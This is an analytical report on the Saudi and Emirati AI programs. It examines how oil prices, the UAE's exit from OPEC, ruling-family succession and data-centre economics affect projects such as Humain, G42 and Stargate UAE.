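Leaving the oil cartel raises the UAE's revenue if the extra volume outweighs any fall in price. Going from 3.41 to 4.85 million barrels a day raises volume by 42%, so the UAE would earn more even if the price fell by almost 30%, for example from $70 to just above $49, which is about where its budget balances. If Saudi Arabia kept its output unchanged, the same fall would cut its oil revenue by almost 30%, and its budget needs a price close to $90 to balance. The two governments therefore want different things from a cartel.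 This calculation ignores production costs and the share of output that belongs to ADNOC's foreign partners.

The UAE had political as well as financial motives for leaving OPEC. MEED cites a widening quarrel with Riyadh over Yemen, Sudan, Israel and Iran, and a wish to please President Trump, who has long attacked OPEC for keeping prices up. According to Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*, Jorge León of the consultancy Rystad Energy thinks low-cost producers see demand nearing its peak and do not want to leave oil in the ground. The energy minister, Suhail Al-Mazrouei, said the decision was based only on a review of production policy.

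MEED also argues that ending the quota will give Abu Dhabi more cash for chips and data centres. If the UAE sold an extra 1.44 million barrels a day at $70, it would gain about $37 billion a year before costs, more than the price of Stargate UAE. If the extra oil pushed the price down to $60, the gain would fall to $19 billion.

None of that money has arrived, however. The pipeline that avoids the strait can carry only about 1.8 million barrels a day, so the UAE could not export even its old quota while Hormuz was closed. It had also started the campus a year before it left OPEC. Extra oil income would go to ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi government, which have many other uses for it, including ADNOC's $150 billion plan. Even $37 billion a year would cover only about a quarter of the $1.4 trillion the UAE has promised to invest in the United States over ten years. Leaving OPEC will make Abu Dhabi's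 AI spending easier to fund once the strait reopens, but there is no sign that the program depended on it.

The effect on Humain could be larger, and harmful. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were the only OPEC members with much spare capacity, so without the UAE the group will find it harder to defend a price. A weaker cartel hurts the Saudi program more than the Emirati one, because Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, needs a high oil price.

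### After the strait reopens

Peace may strain Saudi Arabia's finances more than war, because oil prices include a war premium that would disappear once tankers moved freely. Celine Bteish, a former IMF analyst, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia was the Gulf state "most exposed to where prices settle once Hormuz reopens". Salman reports that the IMF expects oil to ease toward $70 by 2031.

If oil costs $70 a barrel and Saudi output returns to 9.3 million barrels a day, then on the 2026 figures oil would bring in about 613 billion riyals and other revenue 531 billion, about 1,144 billion in total. With the spending planned for 2027, the deficit would be roughly 250 billion riyals, as large as in the war year. If the kingdom pumped 10.9 million barrels a day, as it did in February, the deficit would shrink to about 140 billion, but that much extra oil, with the UAE also selling freely, could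 easily push the price below $70.

Al-Eqtisadiah's *سيناريوهات إيرادات 2027 تُظهر مرونة أكبر للميزانية السعودية* (2026) lists the finance ministry's own three revenue scenarios for 2027, of 1,134, 1,202 and 1,261 billion riyals. Spending is 1,392 billion in all three, so the low scenario would leave a deficit of 258 billion, which the government evidently plans to cover by borrowing. That helps contractors in 2027, but it would be hard to repeat for five years in a row with interest costs already rising.

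*Fiscal breakeven oil prices seen as key differentiator in GCC outlook* (Alagos, 2026) reports that Benjamin Young, who oversees S&P's ratings of governments in the region, expects the oil prices at which Gulf governments balance their budgets to separate strong borrowers from weak ones over the coming year. To judge how a government would cope with cheaper oil, he considers its willingness to postpone capital projects. A rating agency counts that willingness as a strength, but it is the main danger to a data centre waiting for its next delivery of chips. A Saudi government that follows its lenders' advice may therefore be more likely to delay Humain than one that ignores it.

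## Which members of the ruling families back the AI programs, and could the programs outlast them?

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs both PIF and Humain, will decide whether Saudi Arabia follows that advice. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is neither the ruler nor the heir, makes most decisions about AI. How long each program lasts therefore depends partly on relations inside a ruling family, which are much harder for outsiders to follow than the oil price.

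### How a family shares a state

The standard account of these families, *All in the Family* (1999) by the political scientist Michael Herb, tries to explain why the Gulf monarchies survived when so many other Middle Eastern kings fell. According to McDuffee's review, also titled *All in the Family*, Herb distinguishes two kinds of monarchy. In a dynastic monarchy, the kind found in all six Gulf states, the ruling family takes the key offices of the state. In the other kind, the king manoeuvres between the army, the parliament and the parties, and falls when he can no longer balance them. Of Herb's seven examples of the second kind, which include Egypt, Iraq and Iran, only Jordan and Morocco still have kings.

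A ruler's relatives can help him stay in power, support a rival or remove him. He secures their cooperation by giving them ministries and other posts, which gives them a reason to protect the whole system. This is an elite bargain, in which powerful people and families share offices and income in return for supporting the ruler. The bargain also restrains him. In 1964 the Al Saud family deposed King Saud, who had promoted his own sons at his brothers' expense.

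The bargain protects monarchies better than individual monarchs. In *All in the Family*, a commentary that borrows Herb's title, Brown (2017) points out that two of Qatar's four emirs since independence lost the throne in a coup and that Oman's sultan overthrew his own father. He accepts Herb's explanation of why the regimes last but warns that "policies are tied to the rise and fall of personalities". Herb's theory therefore gives an AI company little assurance of keeping the same backer, because a ruler who keeps his relatives loyal by giving them control of state bodies may need to take one from an uncle and give it to a son.

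### Agencies that belong to princes

Hertog's research on Saudi Arabia describes what happens to government departments that rulers use in this way. *Shaping the Saudi state* draws on American and British diplomatic files covering 1951 to 1962, when oil income was rising fast and most Saudis had no contact with any government office. Princes could design the new state almost as they liked.

In 1951 one of the founding king's grandsons became Saudi Arabia's minister of both health and interior, reportedly so that his rank would match the defence minister's. Two years later the kingdom nearly acquired two government airlines because two princes could not agree. When Prince Talal resigned as communications minister in 1955, his portfolio went to the finance ministry, since choosing one prince would have offended the others. Hertog calls this pattern "form follows family". As far as he could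 tell, no prince lost a post for poor performance in the 1950s or 1960s.

This freedom ended as the agencies grew and each gathered employees, contractors and clients who resisted change. Hertog's *Princes, brokers and bureaucrats* (2011) describes the resulting state as separate fiefdoms, some wasteful, some passive and a few "insulated islands of remarkable efficiency". A single fiefdom could make policy quickly, but policies that required several to cooperate often failed. Hertog's cases include the reform of foreign investment and the effort to replace foreign workers with Saudis.

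A data centre needs land, water, a grid connection and chips, which usually involve different agencies. An AI program therefore gains a lot from a sponsor who can give orders to all of those agencies, and would lose that advantage if the next sponsor controlled only one.

### Has one man replaced the family?

Davidson argues in *From Sheikhs to Sultanism* that Mohammed bin Salman and the UAE's president, Mohammed bin Zayed, have replaced the old consensus among senior sheikhs with a modern form of "sultanism", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a system in which the administration and the army become the ruler's personal instruments. Davidson surveyed residents of both countries and interviewed citizens who had worked for the two governments, along with 53 other businesspeople, academics and activists. He found that each leader had gathered a small circle of trusted lieutenants and taken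 personal control of the main parts of the economy.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Mohammed Bin Salman* argues that the Saudi crown prince's rise effectively ended the dynastic model, and an analyst quoted in The New Arab's *Game of Thobes* expected the new system to be "more brittle" than the old one.

The most detailed objections come from Alshateri (2021), in a review also titled *From Sheikhs to Sultanism*. He used to teach at the UAE's National Defense College, so he is hardly neutral, but several of his points are strong. He argues that scholars have applied "sultanism" to so many countries that the word explains little. Traditional Gulf rulers always had wide discretion, and Weber never made clear how much discretion counts as sultanism. A modern state is also too big for one man to run, so the ruler has to govern through what the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca called a "second stratum"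 of officials. A ruler who strays too far from custom also gives his relatives a reason to remove him. Alshateri adds that Davidson's earlier book, *After the Sheikhs*, wrongly predicted that the Gulf monarchies would collapse within about five years.

Davidson's argument fits Saudi Arabia better than Abu Dhabi. Relatives can remove a ruler only if they control something he needs. Until 2015, different branches of the Al Saud ran the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the National Guard. Mohammed bin Salman took over defence that year. In 2017 he replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, the interior minister, as crown prince, and the king dismissed the late King Abdullah's son Mutaib from the National Guard. In Abu Dhabi, several of the ruler's close relatives still control large institutions.

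Haykel (2017), in *Saudi Arabia's Game of Thrones*, sees the crown prince's rise as a return to the absolute monarchy of the founder, King Abdulaziz. If he is right, the obvious precedent for the end of the crown prince's rule is the founder's death. Abdulaziz ruled personally, but as he weakened the princes began dividing the state among themselves, and within eleven years of his death in 1953 they deposed his successor.

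### Who controls Abu Dhabi's program

Sheikh Tahnoon holds most of the relevant posts. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser as of October 2026. He also chairs the bodies in the first four rows below.

| Body | Chair | Other family members and senior officials |
|---|---|---|
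| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon | Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi on the board |
| MGX | Sheikh Tahnoon | Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi attend board meetings |
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Sheikh Tahnoon | Crown Prince Khaled is vice-chairman; Al Mubarak is secretary general; Al Zaabi is a member |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Sheikh Tahnoon | Crown Prince Khaled and Al Zaabi on the board |
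| Mubadala | Sheikh Mansour, the president's brother | Al Mubarak is chief executive |
| L'imad | Crown Prince Khaled, the president's eldest son | Al Zaabi is chief executive |

The council sets AI policy for the emirate and created MGX in March 2024, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's 2nd Board meeting of 2025*. MGX therefore began as a state body, though it shares a chairman with G42. When the president reconstituted the council, he kept Tahnoon in charge with the crown prince as his deputy (Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*).

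Some of the program's foreign support depends on Tahnoon personally. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that in June 2023 the White House arranged for him to meet senior executives of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called him a "dear personal friend". When G42 gave up its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to satisfy Washington, the shares went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager linked to Tahnoon. Another chairman might have found it harder to reassure Washington while keeping the shares with a firm linked to him.

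Other ties would outlast Tahnoon more easily. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Egon Durban of the American investment firm Silver Lake sit on G42's board (Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*). MGX has raised $49 billion through an AI fund (Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*), and a new chairman could not easily ignore contracts with outside investors. Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi are good examples of Mosca's second stratum. They work for Tahnoon's companies, Sheikh Mansour's fund and the crown prince's fund, so either could keep G42 and MGX running if the leadership changed.

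### How Tahnoon lost ADQ

One of Tahnoon's funds, ADQ, has already become part of a fund chaired by Crown Prince Khaled. Abu Dhabi founded ADQ in 2018, and it owned the airline Etihad, the emirate's ports and railways, and its main power and nuclear companies. In January 2026 Khaled became chairman of L'imad, a fund launched the year before. On 29 January ADQ's chief executive, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, left to run Lunate, and the next day Abu Dhabi folded the $263 billion ADQ into L'imad (Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026)). The announcement did not mention Tahnoon. The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which also oversees ADIA, Mubadala and the oil company ADNOC, ordered the transfer, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*.

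L'Orient Today's *In Abu Dhabi, a new generation to lead a sovereign wealth fund* describes the merger as an unprecedented transfer to the next generation that effectively sidelines Tahnoon. Some observers had expected Tahnoon to become crown prince in 2023, but the president chose Khaled. Abu Dhabi used a fund in a similar way in 2002, when it created Mubadala to strengthen Mohammed bin Zayed while his father ruled.

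"Sidelined" is too strong a word for Tahnoon, however, because he kept ADIA, a far larger fund than ADQ. In May he chaired its board with the crown prince present, according to Sharjah 24's *ADIA's Board of Directors holds its first meeting for 2026* (2026). He still chaired MGX in October, when its board reviewed its part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. The family seems to have given the heir the companies that run the emirate and left AI with his uncle. The crown prince also appears to support his uncle's work, since a photograph in Nagraj's *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (2026) shows him in Athens with Emirati and Greek representatives on the occasion of G42's agreements there.

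ADQ's merger into L'imad is the closest precedent for what could happen to G42 and MGX. Abu Dhabi sold none of its main companies in the merger, and officials promised to keep the same investment policy (The National's *Abu Dhabi to consolidate assets of ADQ under L'imad* (2026)). But ADQ, one of the fastest-growing state investors in the world, disappeared after less than eight years. By July, L'imad was changing its senior executives and reorganising parts of the portfolio, according to Al Bayan. ADQ had also agreed in 2025 to put up to $12.5 billion into power plants for American data centres, as Alexander notes. It is not clear whether L'imad will spend as much.

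The merger also gave the crown prince leverage over the AI program, because the power company TAQA and the nuclear company ENEC now belong to his fund. The AI campus will need about as much electricity as a large city. A quarrel between the crown prince and his uncle Tahnoon could therefore slow the campus even if Tahnoon kept all his AI posts.

### Mohammed bin Salman's hold on PIF and Humain

The Saudi program has one sponsor, Mohammed bin Salman. In March 2015 King Salman's government moved PIF from the finance ministry to a new economic council under Mohammed bin Salman, who used the fund to pay for his main projects. He also chairs the board of SDAIA, the AI regulator. PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, became chairman of Aramco in 2019, so Aramco's stake in Humain, alongside PIF's, did not bring in another sponsor. No other senior prince has a visible role in Humain.

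King Salman is 90 and the crown prince is 41, so the next succession should change nothing at Humain. The one after that is much harder to predict. In 2017, when Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, the king amended the Basic Law, the kingdom's nearest equivalent to a constitution. The amendment requires a king who is a grandson of the founder to choose an heir from a different branch of the family. Brown reads the change as a signal to the other branches that the family still rules, but doubts it will hold because a king can amend the law again. Mohammed bin Salman has not named an heir, so nobody outside his line has a reason to learn Humain's business or defend it.

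Brown shows how little such documents bind a king with the decree that King Abdullah issued in 2014, which made his half-brother Muqrin deputy crown prince and barred any amendment. Abdullah died in January 2015, and King Salman had removed Muqrin by the end of April. This commitment problem leaves a building target for 2034 with very little protection, since even a formal decree on the succession was overturned within four months of Abdullah's death.

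### Qatar's less personal program

The emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, controls the Qatar Investment Authority through an economic council that he chairs. In 2023 he replaced the prime minister as QIA's chairman with the central bank governor, Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed Al Thani, another member of the ruling family. Qai is a QIA company, and no prince is as closely identified with it as Tahnoon is with G42. It is therefore less exposed to one person's fall from power, but nobody powerful has much to lose if it stays small.

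QIA has already lost a powerful sponsor and kept investing under new managers. Sheikh Hamad bin Jassim, who was prime minister, foreign minister and the fund's chief executive, had led its purchases of famous European companies and buildings. He lost all three posts in 2013, when the previous emir took what AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, calls the "highly unusual" step of handing power to his son.

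### What became of King Abdullah's projects

Saudi Arabia provides more cases from 2015. Within a week of taking the throne, King Salman dismissed two sons of his predecessor, Abdullah, as governors of Riyadh and Mecca and abolished a dozen government councils and committees. Abdullah's main projects fared very differently from one another.

The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, which opened in 2009 with its own endowment, did well. Mohammed bin Salman became chairman of its trustees and gave it a new strategy in 2023. The government signed $22.5 billion of contracts for the Riyadh metro in 2013, and it opened years late, in December 2024. The crown prince's Vision 2030 plan criticized the King Abdullah Financial District, a cluster of mostly empty towers in 2015, because nobody had considered whether it made economic sense. PIF took the district over, finished much of it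 and moved its headquarters there.

The King Abdullah City for Atomic and Renewable Energy, which Abdullah founded in 2010, had the least to show for its plans and lost the most. It had proposed 54 GW of renewable power by 2032. After 2015 the energy ministry took over renewables and set a first target of 9.5 GW, while the agency kept some nuclear and research work. In 2019 the government adopted a target of 58.7 GW by 2030, slightly more than the agency had proposed. A good plan can be revived years later under a different agency, but AI chips would be out of date by then.

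The oil price had halved in the months before Abdullah died, which weakens these cases as evidence, since some of the delays would probably have happened under him too. Comparing the projects with each other is more informative because they all faced the same oil price. The ones the new leadership kept were already open or had contractors and buildings that would have been embarrassing to abandon.

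An institution can also survive when one branch of the family loses control of it, as the Saudi National Guard did. Abdullah commanded the Guard for decades and passed it to his son Mutaib. When Mutaib lost the post in 2017, another prince replaced him. The Royal Guard, which King Saud had built up under one of his sons, did not stay independent. The defence ministry absorbed it after Saud's defeat in 1964, because his enemies already had an army of their own and did not need a second.

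By these standards, a new ruler would probably keep the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, since the halls exist and American companies want to use them. Humain's first sites would also be worth keeping if customers had moved in. The other 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus and most of Humain's 6 GW are more like King Abdullah's plan for 54 GW of renewable power. MGX's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would hold their value whoever was chairman, but they would also be attractive to a new ruler's son.

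### Why Kuwait fell behind

Kuwait is a useful comparison for judging whether concentrated power helps AI programs, because it is wealthy like Abu Dhabi and Qatar but has had a different political system. Its elected parliament could question ministers, block laws and refuse to confirm the emir's choice of crown prince. In December 2008 the government cancelled a $17 billion chemical venture with the American company Dow days before it was due to start, after members of parliament attacked the deal. Kuwait later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. That history would have given a foreign AI company good reason to prefer Abu Dhabi.

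Herb gave a more general explanation in his 2014 book *The Wages of Oil*. Most Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, so they gain little from private business and vote for higher public salaries. Citizens of the UAE have no such vote, and ruling families that own companies and land there pursue growth because they benefit from it directly.

Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, which allows a rough check on whether parliament had been holding back the country's AI program. Ten months later the government issued a public debt law that parliament had resisted since 2017. Kuwait's first national AI strategy also dates from 2024. But when the war began in February 2026, after almost two years without a parliament, Kuwait still had no equivalent of Humain or G42. Saudi Arabia took about six months to go from launching Humain to getting its first chip licences.

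Kuwait's lag has other explanations that are at least as good. The country had three emirs between 2020 and 2023, all in their eighties or nineties, and none had a son or brother in the role that Tahnoon plays in Abu Dhabi. Electricity shortages forced rolling power cuts in the summer of 2024, which would have made a gigawatt of data centres hard to justify. Kuwait's sovereign fund exists mainly to save for future generations by investing abroad. The electricity shortage and the fund's purpose have nothing to do with parliament, and the lack of an interested prince supports Alexander's view that the Gulf programs started because particular leaders cared about AI.

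The comparison suggests that removing a parliament lets a government act faster but does not give it a reason to build data centres. With the same freedom from parliament, Saudi Arabia or Abu Dhabi could become as inactive as Kuwait under a ruler with no interest in AI.

### What each view predicts at a succession

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, Shihabi argues that the Saudi monarchy needed a decisive leader who could impose his will on an entitled elite, including a rapidly growing number of royal relatives. Such a leader can override ministries that want an AI program's money for themselves. Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO says in DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) that the UAE has invested too much in AI to turn back.

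His argument is only partly convincing. Money already spent is no reason for a new ruler to buy the next generation of chips. Even a secure sponsor drops projects. For example, plans for a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, part of Abu Dhabi's effort to build computing capacity abroad, ended in May 2026.

The opposing view is that a program with a single sponsor has nobody else to defend it. Phenomenal World attributes part of the Saudi bet on AI to Mohammed bin Salman's fascination with American technological futurism, and an heir might not share it. On this view, officials would also hesitate to sign anything large during a transition, because they would not know whose approval counted.

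The two views predict different things for each likely change at the top.

| Change | If concentrated power protects the program | If the program hangs on one person |
|---|---|---|
| Khaled becomes ruler of Abu Dhabi | G42 and MGX keep their managers and budgets | L'imad or a new fund takes over MGX, and the campus slows during the reshuffle |
| Tahnoon loses his AI posts | Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi or another prince takes over with little delay | American partners wait to see who can now speak for Abu Dhabi |
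| Mohammed bin Salman becomes king | No change | No change |
| Mohammed bin Salman dies or loses power | PIF and Aramco keep funding Humain on commercial grounds | New leaders review everything, and unbuilt sites stop first |

Abu Dhabi looks better placed for a succession than Saudi Arabia. Its heir, Khaled, is already vice-chairman of the AI council, and senior officials work for both him and his uncle. If Khaled took over MGX, the ADQ merger suggests that he would keep the investments and replace some of the people. The greater danger is an open quarrel in the family, which would delay data-centre plans because Khaled and his uncle control different parts of them.

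Humain will probably face a change of sponsor later than G42, since Mohammed bin Salman could rule for forty years. That makes his backing unusually stable, but its eventual end is unusually hard to foresee. An early or violent end to his rule would hurt Humain more than a similar event in Abu Dhabi would hurt G42, because his possible successors include relatives he pushed aside, who would inherit a company closely associated with him. Fahd's team dropped or renegotiated every petrochemical project it inherited in 1975, and it had far less reason to resent the previous sponsor.

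## Could selling computing power replace oil income?

A data-centre company that earned as much as an oilfield would be safe under almost any ruler. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, raised that prospect at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. "Instead of exporting oil, we will export data," he said, adding that the kingdom would then have no need to export energy, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia to become global data export hub*. Saudi power stations would supply computers in the kingdom, and foreign customers would receive the results by cable. To reassure Europeans and Americans worried about control of their data, he promised to protect data centres like embassies, as Argaam's *Saudi Arabia aims to export data instead of oil* (2025) also reported.

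The UAE has been more cautious. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, talks about exporting AI services, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that the government has no official target for replacing energy exports with them.

Computing income could meet three of Beblawi's four conditions for a rentier state. Foreigners would pay it, few citizens would do the work, and state-owned companies would collect much of the money. Whether it could meet the fourth, that rent predominates in the economy, depends on how much profit is left after costs. A barrel of Gulf oil costs a few dollars to pump and sells for many times as much, whereas a company that rents out computing power spends most of its income on equipment bought abroad.

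### One gigawatt for one year

In late 2025 IREN, a company with data centres in Texas, agreed to provide Microsoft with 200 MW of Nvidia chips for five years at about $1.94 billion a year. At that price, a gigawatt would earn $9.7 billion a year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates roughly $10 billion from a large contract for Google's chips, so IREN's price does not look unusual.

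*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site in the United States at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's detailed model charges 24% of the price of chips and networking to each year, and 13% of the price of buildings, to cover wear and financing. With running costs, the yearly total is $8.5 billion. These figures imply that chips and networking cost about $24 billion and everything else about $14 billion.

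Electricity is a small expense. Epoch assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. One gigawatt of computers running all year then uses 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh), which costs $0.59 billion at Epoch's American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. *The Landlord Question*, Marks's analysis for AGSI, puts the Saudi tariff for cloud computing at 4.8 cents, which would cut the bill to $0.34 billion.

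| Saudi Arabia, 1 GW | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Rental income | 9.7 |
| Electricity | –0.3 |
| Maintenance, staff and other running costs | –0.3 |
| Wear on chips and networking ($24 billion over 5 years) | –4.8 |
| Wear on buildings and power equipment ($14 billion over 15 years) | –0.9 |
| Financing | –1.9 |
| Profit | 1.5 |

The five- and fifteen-year lifetimes are assumptions that separate wear from financing. Together the two come to the amount in Epoch's model.

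The profit is sensitive to nearly everything in the table. IREN ordered $5.8 billion of equipment for its 200 MW, or $29 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the profit falls to about $0.3 billion. If the chips last only three years, Epoch's total cost rises to about $13 billion a year, which would mean a loss of about $3 billion. If they last seven years, the cost drops to $7 billion, which would double the profit. A 15% fall in rents would eliminate the profit.

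A sovereign fund that paid for everything itself would also keep the money otherwise owed to lenders, so it would earn about $3.4 billion a year on $38 billion, or 9%. That is a respectable return, but a fund might hope for something similar from foreign shares, without having to protect a data center from missiles.

### Who keeps the margin?

The chipmaker earns the most. The LessWrong post estimates Nvidia's margin at up to $14 billion per gigawatt, or $2.8 billion a year over a five-year contract, which is about a quarter of what the AI company pays. In the example above, the owner of the chips makes roughly half as much and bears the risk that they go out of date.

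A host that provides only the building and the power connection makes far less. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a ten-year lease on a 60 MW site, which works out at about $1.7 billion a year per gigawatt. At Humain's rule of thumb of $11–12 million per megawatt, depreciation and financing for a comparable building would cost about $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt. That would leave the landlord less than $0.2 billion, before maintenance. Humain's largest customers buy their own chips, so this kind of hosting may make up much of its business.

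A model's developer keeps what users pay beyond the cost of computing. Gulf funds can share in that money only as shareholders, and so far owning shares has been a better business than selling computing power. According to Alexander, Mubadala bought Anthropic shares in a $500 million deal in 2024, at about a tenth of their price in early 2026. The paper gain of about $4.5 billion equals a year's profit on three gigawatts of data centre capacity. Daoud counts income from foreign investments as rent, which by his definition makes the shares a purer source of rent than the data centres.

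Marks describes a Saudi ambition to stabilise the long-term price of computing much as OPEC does for crude oil. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why that would be difficult. Oil is found in particular places, whereas computing depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. The Gulf states have energy and data centres, but so do many other countries. Alexander cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of AI data-centre capacity worldwide by 2030. Humain's 3 GW and the Abu Dhabi campus's full 5 GW would together make up about 5% of that.

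### Compared with a $10 change in the oil price

Based on the 2026 figures, each $1 change in the oil price is worth about 7.4 billion riyals ($2 billion) a year to the Saudi government. If the UAE produced at its last OPEC+ target of 3.41 million barrels a day, a $10 change would be worth about $12 billion a year, before deducting costs and foreign partners' share.

| | Planned capacity | Yearly profit if a state company owns the chips | Yearly profit if it owns only the buildings | Effect of $10 on the oil price |
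|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 6 GW by 2034 | $9 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| UAE | 5 GW, no date | $7.5 billion | Under $1 billion | $12 billion |

If Humain met its entire 2034 target and owned every chip, its profit would offset a fall of about $4.50 in the price of a barrel of oil. If PIF and Aramco also supplied all the capital, they would earn about $20 billion a year, enough to offset a $10 fall, but they would first have to spend $228 billion. Replacing all of Saudi Arabia's 2026 oil revenue with profits from computing would take about 117 GW of capacity, three-quarters of what McKinsey projects for the world.

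Al-Jadaan also said at Davos that the kingdom could pump another million barrels of oil a day, but he doubted that this would help (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s non-oil GDP defying expectations, finance minister tells World Economic Forum*). At $70 a barrel, that would bring in about $26 billion a year before costs, as much as the profit on 17 GW of computing capacity. But selling the extra oil would push the price down.

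Computing also gives much less protection than oil in a bad year. Even at $13 a barrel in 1998, Gulf oil sold for more than it cost to produce. A data centre whose costs take up 85% of its income loses money if that income falls by more than 15% and its costs stay the same.

### Who pays for the cheap electricity?

Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of a site full of AI chips in Epoch's model, so even free power would save only 7%. Marks cites an estimate by KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, that low power prices cut the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%. That is too high for such a site, but KAPSARC may have had ordinary data centres in mind, where the computers are cheaper. Heat reduces the saving further. At the Gulf's average energy overhead of 80%, the Saudi power bill would be $0.54 billion a year, almost as much as the American one, though new halls with liquid cooling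 should have a lower overhead.

The tariff may also be below the cost of supplying new power, because published tariffs reflect the average cost of existing supply, while large AI sites need new power stations, transmission lines and desalination plants. Data centres use about 1% of Saudi electricity now, and in KAPSARC's high-growth scenario they could use up to 11.6% by 2030. Marks argues that the state can absorb the shortfall at 1% but that at 11% it could become a fiscal liability, which the government might pass on to utilities, factories or households. Charging the operators instead would reduce the price advantage that is supposed to attract them.

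Each cent per kilowatt-hour of underpricing would cost the state about $70 million a year per gigawatt. If the gap were three cents, which is a guess because nobody publishes the true figure, the subsidy would be about $210 million. That would be a seventh of the profit if Humain owned the chips. If Humain rented out only the building, the subsidy would exceed the whole profit, and the state would lose money by supplying electricity to foreign companies.

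The cost looks manageable nationally. Saudi Arabia generates a little over 400 TWh a year, so 11.6% would be about 46 TWh. A gap of three cents per kilowatt-hour would then cost about $1.4 billion, roughly 2% of the 2026 deficit. The political risk could be greater, because the 2027 budget already cuts utility subsidies and households paying more for air conditioning might resent the price that an American cloud company pays.

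In Abu Dhabi, the difficulty is finding enough power. At its full size of 5 GW, the campus could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. That is about what the Barakah nuclear plant produces. The solar and battery plant that will mainly serve data centres should supply about 1 GW around the clock, a fifth of what the campus could draw. Gas would probably have to cover much of the rest, leaving less to sell abroad.

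The Gulf states have a political advantage over American developers in building data centres. Alexander reports that local campaigns in the United States have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, partly over electricity prices. In the Gulf, subsidies hide the cost from households and protest is rare.

### Who has agreed to buy?

Humain's known customers are mostly American, and some of its agreements with them are firmer than others. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud company, will be the anchor customer for the first 100 MW at Oxagon, taking up to 50 MW, but under a preliminary framework agreement. The October deal with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips, but EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the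 announcement did not include a contract value. Press reports also don't include the length of the agreements with Together AI, Amazon and xAI. IREN, by comparison, has a five-year contract with Microsoft that includes a 20% payment in advance. Banks can lend against a contract like that far more easily than against a framework agreement.

Some of these customers have received Saudi money. Humain invested in xAI, which plans to take 500 MW, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Humain is also a major investor in Luma AI, an American company that said it could move some of its computing to the kingdom once Humain's chips arrived. Humain's planned venture fund would also require some recipients to do their computing in Saudi Arabia. These deals fill data centers, and the investments may pay off, but part of the rent is Saudi capital returning to the kingdom.

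The same overlap exists in Abu Dhabi on a larger scale. G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with the emirate that include public-sector uses of its models, while regional funds discuss joining a financing round of $20–30 billion. Abu Dhabi would then be OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder. According to Reuters, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster will be able to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. In April 2026 the government set a goal to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Xiao says the campus could reach four billion people, but G42 has named no overseas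 customers.

Domestic demand can keep a program going, as it did for Saudi wheat, and the government may get useful services for its money. But domestic sales bring in no foreign income, so they cannot replace oil exports. Ordinary cloud business is also growing. Operating data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia rose from 68 MW in 2021 to more than 440 MW in April 2026, according to the communications ministry's *Saudi Arabia Strengthens Its Global Position in Artificial Intelligence* (MCIT, 2026).

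Marks doubts that Western demand is deep enough to fill Humain's planned capacity. The leading American developers have committed most of their model training to American suppliers through 2027. Running finished models for businesses is a larger market, but those customers care about price and delay, and Gulf sites have to compete with data centers in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. It is also unsettled whose law would govern a model trained in Saudi Arabia. Chinese companies would be natural customers, but Washington would object.

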